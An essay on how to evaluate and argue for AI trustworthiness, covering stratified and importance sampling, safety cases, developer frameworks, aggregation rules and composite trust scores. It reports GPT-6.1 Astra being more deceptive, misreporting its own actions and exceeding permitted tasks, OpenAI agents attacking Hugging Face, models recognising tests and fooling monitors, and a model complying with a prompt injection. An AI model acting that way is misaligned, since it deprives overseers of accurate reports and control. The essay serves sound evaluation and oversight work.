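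### Oversampling severe cases

If the evaluator knows roughly where the grave failures occur, she can test those areas more heavily. In stratified sampling, she divides real use into groups, tests each one separately, and weights each result by the group's share of use. If the clinic ran 600 trials in proportion to use, it would test authorised actions only 12 times. If it instead ran 100 trials of each task, it would learn far more about authorised actions, and it would still get an unbiased average by weighting each task's result by its share of use, which is 0.02 for authorised actions.

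Testing dangerous situations directly helps most when they are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns a patient whose address a court has ordered everyone to keep secret, and the assistant reveals the address in 5% of these cases. That is 50 disclosures in a million uses. A random sample of 300 requests would have only a 1.5% chance of including one. If all 300 requests concerned such patients, the evaluator would see about 15 disclosures. If she saw none, the upper bound for this group would be 1%, or 10 disclosures in a million uses overall. A random sample of 300 with no disclosures would give a bound of 10,000. But the lower bound covers only disclosures of these addresses, and it depends on the figure of one in 1,000. If such requests are three times as common, the bound is three times as high.

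Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's answers. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then sample answers from the altered model and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely from the altered model counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased if the altered model could produce every answer the original could, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. However, it estimates the failure rate for one request at a time, and the evaluator still has to know which requests people will make.

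### Unknown situations, changing use and adversaries

An evaluator can oversample only the situations she has thought of. The 300 trials with protected addresses give her no evidence about, for example, a letter that reveals a pregnancy to a relative who shares the patient's email account. A random sample of use can turn up cases nobody foresaw, but only if they are common enough. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They add that even oversampling old conversations would not reveal a danger that comes from a new tool.

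Use also changes, so logs of past use may not match the future use that the distribution P in the formula describes. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that errors from changes in the mix of conversations did not exceed a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for a series of similar models released a few months apart, but they warn against applying it to a model with substantially new abilities. A good result can also change how people use a system. A clinic that learns that its assistant averages 0.978 may stop reading the letters and start giving it complaints to answer, although the work behind that score included no unread letters or complaints.

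Adversaries are a deeper problem, because they choose the situation. Someone who wants a patient's records will look for wording that works and then reuse it. If a trick succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person who tries it 5,000 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. He can also improve the trick as he goes, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Such messages may be a tiny share of last year's logs, but the clinic can't assume the same for next year, when more people may know what the assistant can access.

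When a system faces an adversary, its trustworthiness depends on how badly it does in the worst situation he can create, and no set of frequency weights makes an average measure that. Evaluators can search for that situation, but Jones and colleagues observe that evaluators can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place, and their own forecasts assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test. If skilled testers spend a month trying to extract records from the clinic's assistant and fail, the clinic has some reason for confidence. However, it can't use their failure to put an upper bound on the failure rate, because the testers were not a random sample of the people who will try.

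## The view that an overall claim needs an argument, not a score

The clinic now has six task scores, an average weighted by use, and the result of a month of testing in which skilled testers failed to extract any records. No formula combines these, because the testers' failure isn't a rate. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power deal with mixed evidence by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

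The UK's AI Security Institute has encouraged AI developers to do the same. Its definition of a safety case, which Anthropic has adopted, requires evidence and a valid, comprehensible argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the institute, explain how safety cases can help developers decide whether a system meets the thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they list the main risks and how they will measure and reduce them. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can also help show decision-makers that a system is safe, though the method still has open research questions.

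On this view, scores are only part of the evidence for a general claim about an AI system. Before making such a claim, people must explain how the evidence supports it and answer the known doubts.

### A small case for the clinic

Suppose the clinic wants System B to send appointment letters that no doctor has read. "System B is trustworthy" is too vague to argue for, so the clinic claims more narrowly that, for the next six months, at most 1 in 1,000 of B's appointment letters will reach a patient with a serious error in it, such as another patient's details. The clinic then divides this claim into four sub-claims. The evidence given for each is invented for this example.

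| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B makes a serious error in at most 6 letters per 1,000 | B made mistakes in 6% of test letters, and doctors judged a tenth of these serious | The test notes were tidier than real ones | The clinic repeats the test with notes that doctors dictated at the end of a shift |
| A checking program stops at least 5 in 6 of these letters | It caught 54 of 60 errors that staff planted | It uses the same records as B, so it can't detect an outdated address | Receptionists confirm each patient's address at every visit |
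| B sends nothing except appointment letters | The mail server rejects everything else | B might find a way round the server | B can't use any other account, and testers couldn't get it past the server |
| B remains the system that the clinic tested | The vendor has promised to announce updates | The vendor might forget | The clinic's software records the model's version, and the case lapses if it changes |

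The first two sub-claims give the figure in the main claim. If there are 6 serious errors per 1,000 and one in six gets through, 1 per 1,000 remains. The other two sub-claims ensure that this calculation covers everything B sends.

Setting the argument out this way shows where the evidence is weak. The checking program has to catch at least 83% of serious errors. It caught 90% of the planted ones, but with only 60 trials the true rate could be as low as 80%, which would let through 1.2 serious errors per 1,000 letters. If staff planted 300 errors and the program caught 270, the lower limit would be about 86%, which is enough. The clinic also needs more than 100 test letters, since 6 mistakes in 100 is compatible with a true rate twice as high. Better scheduling scores would raise B's average but wouldn't support this claim.

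The mail server's restriction applies whatever anyone asks B to do, so the clinic doesn't have to predict how B would respond to untested requests. Simion and Willard-Kyle wouldn't credit B for what the server does, but the clinic's claim is about the letters patients receive.

The case also covers only safety, so an assistant that never sent a letter would satisfy it. To argue that B is trustworthy, the clinic would need to add a sub-claim that B gets the letters written.

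### Evidence that isn't a test score

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Such an explanation needs evidence about training, which task evaluations don't provide.

Some proposed arguments rest mostly on that kind of evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a training method in which AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the better argument. The developer must defend four claims:

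- Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of this game, where no debater could gain much by changing strategy.
- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
- Its error rate won't drift past a limit ε during deployment, although training continues.
- A system with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The argument also assumes that the human judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough. An evaluator could check the error rate with tests, but in this argument the rate follows from the equilibrium. The last claim is needed because an average error rate doesn't show where the errors fall. If ε is 1%, an assistant that handles 10,000 requests could make 100 mistakes, and the developer must show that the outcome would be acceptable even if those mistakes fell on the 100 requests where they would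 do the most harm.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for its results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

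The documents would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) article for a Chinese financial news site. To show that training isn't teaching the model to misbehave, the developer would look for exercises that reward cheating and track whether the model recognises tests. For containment, it would repeatedly attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model runs, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. A live monitor would look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover deployment, so a developer could follow all of them and still have no case for the clinic's letters.

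OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. According to the paper, a model must pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before its public release. The company also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Its written reasoning gives some evidence about what goes on inside it, provided that reasoning is reasonably complete.

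At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. It can't determine this from separate scores. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if the same trick defeats all of them, they fail together one time in ten. A model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be clever enough to fool a monitor, so a developer who relies on several safeguards needs an argument that they don't share a weakness. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

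Real use can also reveal problems that tests missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited internal trial of a model trained for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A safety case has to change when such failures appear. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI would have a plan ready to pause every affected training run as soon as a new problem undermined the case.

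### How Anthropic and OpenAI have reached their verdicts

Anthropic presents some of its overall verdicts as arguments. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it argues that there is a "very low but not negligible" risk that the model's autonomous actions will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report leaves out threats that center on deliberate misuse by people, so its argument, even if sound, doesn't support a verdict on the model in general.

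Anthropic has also argued by comparison with models it has already assessed. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model didn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reasoned roughly as follows:

- Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable general-access model, poses very low alignment risk.
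- Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5.
- Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.
- Opus 5 therefore poses very low alignment risk too.

Many test results support the premises, but to reach the conclusion, Anthropic has to judge which differences between the models matter. It doesn't average the results or rely on any single one. Reusing the assessment of Fable 5 for Opus 5 is reasonable if the models closely resemble each other, and it saves repeating a long assessment. However, any mistake in that assessment carries over to Opus 5, and a model that is no more capable overall may still be more capable at something dangerous.

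Small changes can also add up over several comparisons. If each of five successive models were 10% riskier than the one before, evaluators might notice no difference at any step and could rate the risk "very low" every time, although the last model would be 61% riskier than the original. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic's rating of the risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model. The comparison with earlier models is more informative than the words "very low".

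OpenAI reached the opposite verdict on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and that it didn't always disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

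The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and preventing it from acting without authority. The clinic's System A similarly does better on most tasks but worse at staying within authorised actions.

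The alignment tests in effect acted as a veto, since greater persistence didn't make up for poor results on scope and honesty. But people had to judge how poor was too poor. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and Jain's published remarks don't give a numerical threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. That sounds more like a judgement about a product than the application of a safety rule. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and in November it still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

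Both companies compared a new model with an earlier one, Anthropic to support a favourable verdict and OpenAI to explain an unfavourable one. Such a comparison can show that the new model is worse, which may be enough to stop a release, but it can show that the new model is good enough only if someone has already made that case for the old one.

### The institution behind the system

If a case can include evidence about training, reviewers and the reporting of incidents, then the general claim is partly about an organisation. In philosophy, Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar position from an account of trust in institutions. They treat an AI system as a complex system that operates within a larger institution. This lets them call AI trustworthy without treating it as a moral agent or reducing trustworthiness to reliability.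 On their account, a trustworthy AI system has three features:

- It is competent at the task it has to do.
- It is responsive to the morally salient facts that govern the decisions it informs.
- It publicly provides evidence of its competence and responsiveness.

For example, suppose a benefits office uses a system that accurately identifies late claims and recommends refusing them. If the system ignores a claimant's stay in hospital, it may be competent but it isn't responsive. An evaluator could test for this by adding the hospital stay to the file and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The evidence requirement is different, because two systems can behave identically when only one of them meets it. Publishing a document could make a system more trustworthy, though it wouldn't do the same for a friend. People who depend on an institution usually can't get to know those who run it,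 and an institution that decides what happens to them arguably owes them its reasons.

Purves and colleagues apply their account only to systems that inform decisions about whether someone qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment. The account covers a system that helps choose patients for transplants, but probably not one that writes appointment letters. It also excludes most of what a general-purpose assistant does.

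In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) hold that an assistant is trustworthy if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users' values and interests. This requires developers with the competence to build such an assistant and with suitable motives and commitments. One of their examples is an assistant that seems to book holidays according to its user's preferences but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. It could pass every test of whether its bookings are valid, so checking the developer's contracts would reveal more about its trustworthiness than testing another hundred bookings.

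They want evidence from three levels, because each level has gaps that evidence from the others might fill.

| Level | Examples of evidence | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's design | Evaluations, including studies of how people interact with it | Developers can't foresee every use, and users also depend on what developers do with their data |
| The developer's practices | Testing by teams independent of the builders, and monitoring after release | The developer has commercial motives and can't manage risks to society as a whole by itself |
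| Outside governance | Audits, regulation and ways for users to seek redress | Responsibility may be unclear when one company builds the model and another builds the assistant |

Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case where customers' trust was, or seemed to be, betrayed. The cars did well in official tests because the company had programmed them to recognise the tests. Access to the company's software or internal records could have exposed this, but repeating the tests would not have.

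Manzini and colleagues say that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. A hospital patient who knows nothing about her doctors' motives can still have confidence in them because of professional norms and regulation. A very good safety case might therefore replace trust instead of justifying it, which would be fine for a clinic that just wants its letters to be right. But Manzini and colleagues don't expect the evidence to be complete, and they consider such documents a signal of trustworthiness, not full proof.

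### Bias, hidden weights and self-interest

Someone arguing that a system is safe may look only for evidence that supports this conclusion. Suppose a safe system passes 95% of a developer's tests and an unsafe one passes 80%, and the results are independent. The developer runs 40 tests and reports only 30 that the system passed. This gives a reader almost no evidence of safety, because even the unsafe system would pass at least 30 about 84% of the time. If the full record is 32 passes and 8 failures, those results are about 270 times more likely if the system is unsafe. A report that left out the failures could therefore mislead readers even if its argument were otherwise flawless.

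OpenAI's guidelines include a dissent report meant to counter this bias. Another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. This should help if the dissenter can see every result, and unalterable records make it harder for anyone to remove unfavorable ones. It will help less if the dissenter shares the team's assumptions or hopes to join its next project. A developer could also commit to a list of tests before seeing any results.

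Another objection is that a written argument hides how much weight its author gives each piece of evidence. One reader might take "very low but not negligible" to mean one chance in 100, and another might take it to mean one in 100,000. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a related criticism of developers' safety frameworks, faulting them for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification and leaving their safety levels open-ended.

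Defenders can reply that an average needs weights too, and that a good case at least gives reasons for them. Readers of the clinic's case can see that the checking program has to catch five out of every six errors, and can dispute whether it does. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says the conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Where nobody can calculate such a bound, the objection still applies, and setting out the argument can only show readers which step they disagree about.

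The hardest objection to answer is that the developer usually writes the case. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models. Kasirzadeh wants mechanisms to hold developers accountable for their own safety classifications, especially when they wrongly rate a dangerous system as safe. Manzini and colleagues object to the imbalance of power that arises when only the developer can verify that its system is trustworthy.

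It makes sense for developers to write these cases, because they know most about the system and should bear the burden of proof. But someone else must be able to check the argument and reject it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the senior leaders who review a case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto a training run. This makes it easier to stop a run than to continue one, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors would get enough access to verify the case, and internal oversight bodies could read it. The November account is also fairly weak on oversight, since it says only that an internal advisory group and a board committee "may" review and oversee the company's decisions. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could make their cases easier to compare, but being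 run by three competitors wouldn't make it independent of the industry.

Even an honest, independent review of the developer's case would leave the clinic with work to do. The developer knows how it trained the model, but only the clinic knows that its patients' addresses are often out of date. If a third company sells the assistant, it may know neither. Each of them could write a sound argument about its own part without anyone writing an argument about the letters.

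## How scores should be combined and tasks weighted

Anyone who turns several scores into one verdict uses a rule for combining them, even if the rule is unwritten. In the clinic's results, System A scored at least 0.97 on five tasks and 0.80 on the sixth, staying within authorised actions, while System B scored 0.94 on all six. A manager who glances at these results and decides that A is better overall is probably averaging in her head. Familiar rules rank the two systems differently, since A has the higher average but B has the higher minimum score.

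| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.952 | 0.94 | A |
| Product of the six scores | 0.73 | 0.69 | A |
| Number of tasks won | 5 | 1 | A |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.94 | B |
| Mean with half the weight on authorised actions and a tenth on each other task | 0.891 | 0.94 | B |
| Dominance: at least as good on every task and better on one | No | No | Neither |

If each score comes from 100 independent trials, A's lead of 0.012 under the plain mean is about the size of its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), so it could easily be luck. B's lead of 0.049 under the weighted mean is about twice its standard error.

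### What each rule assumes

The rules differ mainly in how far a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. A plain mean sets no limit on this. A is 0.14 behind B on authorised actions but 0.21 ahead on the other five tasks together, so A has the higher mean. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) says that benchmarks which rank systems this way follow "unspoken utilitarian principles". The mean is a sensible choice when failures do similar, modest harm that adds up, such as wasting ten minutes of a receptionist's time.

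Multiplying the success rates suits a job that needs all six tasks to go right. If failures are independent, A completes 73 such jobs in 100 and B completes 69. But failures may cluster, because a confusing set of notes can cause several tasks to fail at once. If each system's failures overlapped as much as possible, a job would succeed as often as the system's weakest task, which is 80 times in 100 for A and 94 for B. So the clinic needs to know which tasks fail together before it can use this method to choose between the systems. Multiplying also treats a clumsy letter and an unauthorised one as equal failures.

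If the combined score is the minimum, a high score on one task can't make up for a low score on another. This suits a system under attack, since an attacker will look for the weakest task. However, the minimum ignores every other score, so a system with 0.80 on all six tasks would tie with A. It also assumes that 0.80 on one task is worse than 0.94 on another, which isn't obvious if the first task is harmless. Simion and Kelp's rule avoids that assumption when context sets a separate threshold for each task.

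Dominance, which Qi and colleagues use to compare their profiles, is the easiest rule to defend because it needs neither weights nor a common scale. But it often can't rank one profile above another, and this tends to become more likely with each task the evaluator adds.

### Where a weight gets its meaning

A task's weight can have a definite meaning, even though the half weight on authorised actions looks arbitrary. If the clinic wants to minimise expected harm, each task's weight should be proportional to how often the task comes up multiplied by how much harm a failure does, whereas frequency weights leave out the harm.

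In 10,000 jobs at the clinic's usual mix, A makes about 176 ordinary errors and takes 40 unauthorised actions, while B makes 588 and takes 12. If an unauthorised action is k times as bad as an ordinary error, A's total harm is 176 + 40k and B's is 588 + 12k. A is the better choice when k is below about 15, and B is better when k is above that. Giving authorised actions half the total weight amounts to setting k at 49.

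Staff may not need to agree on k. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks that publish a profile of scores and a family of weightings from which users may choose. An evaluator can check whether one system wins under every weighting in the family. A wins if authorised actions get less than 17% of the weight, and B wins if they get more than 27%, however the clinic divides the rest. A doctor who would give them 30% and a privacy officer who would give them 60% can therefore choose B together without agreeing on the weight.

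### Arrow's theorem with tasks as voters

Voting theory offers a way to combine results without putting them on a common scale. Each task ranks the systems, as a voter ranks candidates, and a rule turns these rankings into an overall one. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on such rules. With at least three systems and at least two tasks, none can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
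- **Social ordering:** the result is a complete ranking with no cycles.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every task ranks one system above another, so does the overall ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task settles the overall order whatever the others show.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two systems depends only on how each task orders those two.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which majority voting fails. The researchers compared three language models on formal logic questions, counting accuracy, speed and brevity as one vote each. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model lost to another by two votes to one, so the results form a cycle with no best model. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test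 covering 57 subjects, and the researchers found such cycles in 51 of them.

Another common rule, the mean win rate, scores each system by the share of its head-to-head comparisons that it wins. Because each system gets a single number, the ranking never contains cycles, but the rule violates independence, meaning that adding a system can change how the others rank. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate this with an example of three systems and nine tasks, to which they add a fourth system.

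| Number of tasks | Ranking of three systems | Ranking after adding system 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, systems 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. After another system is added, system 2 has 19 wins and system 1 has 16 (the paper's figure of 17 looks like a mistake). Systems 1 and 2 still compare the same way on every task, but system 2 is now ahead because it beats the added system on all nine. In *Beyond Arrow*, adding Llama-2 to a ranking of 15 models on world history moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15.

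The theorem shows only that no rule is safe for every set of rankings, so a particular set may cause no trouble. It doesn't affect the clinic's choice, because with two systems a majority of tasks gives a clear answer. It also applies only to rankings. A regulator who asks whether a system scores at least 0.90 on confidentiality is comparing it with a fixed standard, so the other systems don't matter. The claim that a system is trustworthy usually involves a fixed standard too.

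### What scores buy, and what they cost

The theorem need not apply if an evaluator combines the scores themselves instead of rankings. A's mean is 0.952 and B's is 0.94 whatever other systems the clinic tests, so adding another system can't reverse their order. This is possible because scores show how far apart two systems are, which rankings leave out.

Taking the mean requires a point on one task to be worth a known amount on another. Suppose the clinic decides that any assistant below 0.75 on authorised actions is useless and rescales that task so that 0.75 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. A's 0.80 becomes 0.20 and B's 0.94 becomes 0.76. The plain means are now 0.85 for A and 0.91 for B, so B wins. Stretching the scale fourfold had the same effect on the ranking as quadrupling the task's weight. If evaluators may stretch each task's scale as they like, the mean no longer gives a fixed ranking.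 *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (2024) notes that several theorists have extended Arrow's result to cardinal preferences, which are scores instead of rankings. Using scores therefore avoids Arrow's result only if they are comparable across tasks.

Tasks may not be comparable even if they all report accuracy. Zhang and Hardt point out that improvements come more easily on some tasks than on others, and that an average rewards a developer for working on the easy ones. An evaluator can use expected harm as a common unit by asking how much worse off people are for each failure. This makes the comparison meaningful, but the evaluator has to judge the harm because the tests don't measure it.

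Evaluators can also settle for a partial ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a paper on comparing search algorithms, observes that evaluators usually aim for a complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem. A partial ranking based on dominance would leave A and B unranked, which seems to describe the clinic's position accurately.

### Diverse tasks make weights matter more

Zhang and Hardt then measured how stable existing benchmarks are. Their index of diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they measured sensitivity by replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their expected order. They searched for the pattern of noise that would change the overall ranking most.

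The more diverse benchmarks were much more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and sensitivity. On OpenLLM, which has six tasks and a diversity of 0.82, the worst pattern reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. On GLUE, with a diversity of 0.16, it reversed 11%. Zhang and Hardt also studied eleven benchmarks that use win rates. They ranked the top fifth of models, then added weaker ones. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, but in over half of these benchmarks some model moved by at least half the length of the ranking.

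The first result is less alarming than it sounds. Keeping only a tenth of a task's correct labels has the same effect on the average as cutting its weight to a tenth, and the search could cut weights to 1% or less. Zhang and Hardt measured how far an opponent free to choose the weights could change the ranking. When every task kept at least half its labels, the figure for OpenLLM fell from 54% to 13%. Unsurprisingly, weights matter when tasks disagree and hardly matter when they agree, so a benchmark that repeated one task a hundred times would be perfectly stable.

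A test of trustworthiness needs tasks that can give different results, because a confidentiality test that always gave the same result as a scheduling test would add nothing. Evaluators should therefore expect the overall verdict to depend on how the tasks are weighted, and it would be a mistake to make the verdict more stable by choosing similar tasks.

Later work has looked for conditions under which voting rules behave well. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues examined 198,702 sets of rankings from MMLU. Majority voting gave a ranking without cycles in 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings. It helps if the models can be arranged along a line, for instance by size, so that performance on each measure peaks at one point and falls on either side. In a different collection of 80 datasets, only 40 gave a well-behaved ranking, though another 21 had a model that beat every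 other.

Some of the agreement arises because the accuracy measures are so similar, differing only in details such as how much extra text an answer may contain. Majority voting avoided cycles 99.9% of the time with two accuracy measures and one efficiency measure, but 81% of the time with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. Two accuracy measures nearly always agree, so they usually outvote the efficiency measure.

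Rules also differ in how easily a developer can exploit them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on directly to move it to the top of a leaderboard. It assumes, in the developer's favour, that such training gives a perfect score on those tasks and doesn't lower scores on others. Among 4,507 models scored on 24 reasoning tasks, the typical model needed 13 tasks under the plain mean, 12 under the median and 22 under the mean win rate. On MMLU, the typical model needed 16 of the 57 subjects under the mean and 44.5 under the win rate.

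The mean is comparatively easy to exploit because very large gains on a few tasks can make up for poor results on the rest. The win rate resists this best, but it depends on which models are compared, so adding a new model can change the results for the others. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, began with win rates partly because its measures had different scales. Its 2025 version, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores, partly to avoid win rates' dependence on the models compared. Both choices were reasonable because they protect against different problems.

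### Composite trust scores in use

*DecodingTrust* (2023), an early test of trustworthiness in language models, combines results within each of several aspects, such as toxicity and stereotyping, to give a model one score per aspect. The toxicity score is 1 minus the expected toxicity of a model's worst answers, averaged across datasets and system prompts. One very toxic answer to a prompt therefore counts even if the model's other answers to it are polite. But good results on some datasets and system prompts can make up for bad results on others, so the choice of which to include acts as a set of weights.

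AILuminate, from the industry non-profit MLCommons, produces an overall grade. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) say in *AILuminate* that it should help non-technical people answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons, suicide and defamation, and a set of AI evaluators classifies whether each answer violates the benchmark's standard. The overall score is the percentage of answers that do. All violations count equally, regardless of severity, and each hazard is weighted by its share of the prompts.

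Suppose each of the 12 categories had 1,000 prompts. A chatbot that gave 10 bad answers in every category would have 120 in total. Another that gave 100 bad answers about weapons and none about anything else would get a better overall score. The separate hazard grades would show the difference, but a buyer who read only the overall grade wouldn't see it.

The choice of reference system also strongly affects the grades. Except for "Excellent", which requires at most 0.1% violating answers, a grade depends on the ratio of a chatbot's violations to those of a reference built from two of the best small, openly available models. A chatbot with 1% violations is "Good" if the reference also has 1%. If the reference later improved to 0.3%, the same chatbot would be "Poor" without having changed. Relative grading encourages developers to keep improving, which is one of its purposes. But a grade of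 "Good" is relative to other chatbots at the time, so a buyer still has to judge whether 1% is acceptable.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) calculates a Composite Trust Score for AI agents. Ten modules each grade one aspect of a recorded run from 0 to 100. Keeping the user's instruction intact and getting correct output from tools each have a weight of 0.15, while security has 0.08. With those weights alone, an agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get 92. The framework therefore caps the composite score at 30 when security, faithfulness to tool output or consistency of execution falls below 30.

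The researchers ran five models once on each of nine tasks, for 45 runs in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last, with a mean score of 22.6. The table gives the other four models' means and some recalculations from the published task scores.

| Tasks counted | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5 | Sarvam 105B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all nine | 95.1 | 80.6 | 57.6 | 45.7 |
| Mean without Email and Jailbreak | 95.6 | 95.0 | 66.9 | 42.6 |
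| Mean without Identity Docs I and Trip Planner | 95.4 | 76.4 | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| Lowest single task | 90 | 30 | 19 | 13 |

The nearly 15-point gap between the top two models comes almost entirely from two tasks, on which GPT-5 hit the cap. Removing a different pair of tasks puts Llama ahead of Sarvam. With one run per task, a single unlucky run could have produced either effect. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own, which weakens the case for trusting its lead.

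The cap prevents strong results from offsetting weak ones within a task, but not across tasks. GPT-5 failed critically on two of nine tasks and still averaged 80.6, which most readers would take for a respectable score.

In some cases the composite also conflicts with the framework's own classifications. On the email task, where a message contained hidden instructions, AgentAudit classified Claude Sonnet 5's conduct as "unsafe compliance" but scored it 91. It classified GPT-5's as "safe by incompetence", meaning that GPT-5 avoided the attack only by failing to understand the task, and scored it 30. Which is worse is debatable, but a 61-point gap in favour of the model that complied is hard to defend in a trust score. Nag and colleagues say that their weights still need empirical calibration. These cases suggest that changing the weights may not be enough, and that the score also needs checking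 against human judgments of whole runs.

### Which tasks to include or weight up

An evaluation can include a task because failures on it matter in themselves, or because its result is evidence about something else. Only the first reason justifies giving the task weight in an average, though the second may justify running many trials of it.

Tasks should get more weight when failure could cause severe harm, and more still when the harm is irreversible. A clinic can rebook an appointment, but it can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a patient's employer. Choosing the weights means putting numbers on harms that are hard to compare. If the receptionist thinks an unauthorised action is five times as bad as an ordinary error and the privacy officer thinks it is fifty times as bad, they may choose different AI assistants. Under any finite weight, enough good scheduling can also outweigh a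 leaked record. A floor prevents this by setting a minimum score that a system must reach whatever its other scores, like the thresholds in Simion and Kelp's rule. But a floor makes tiny differences decisive near the boundary, and for rare, grave failures it may take thousands of trials to show that a system is above it. I would use floors for the few harms that nobody can undo and weight everything else by its stakes, because an arbitrary cutoff seems a smaller fault than letting good scheduling make up for leaks.

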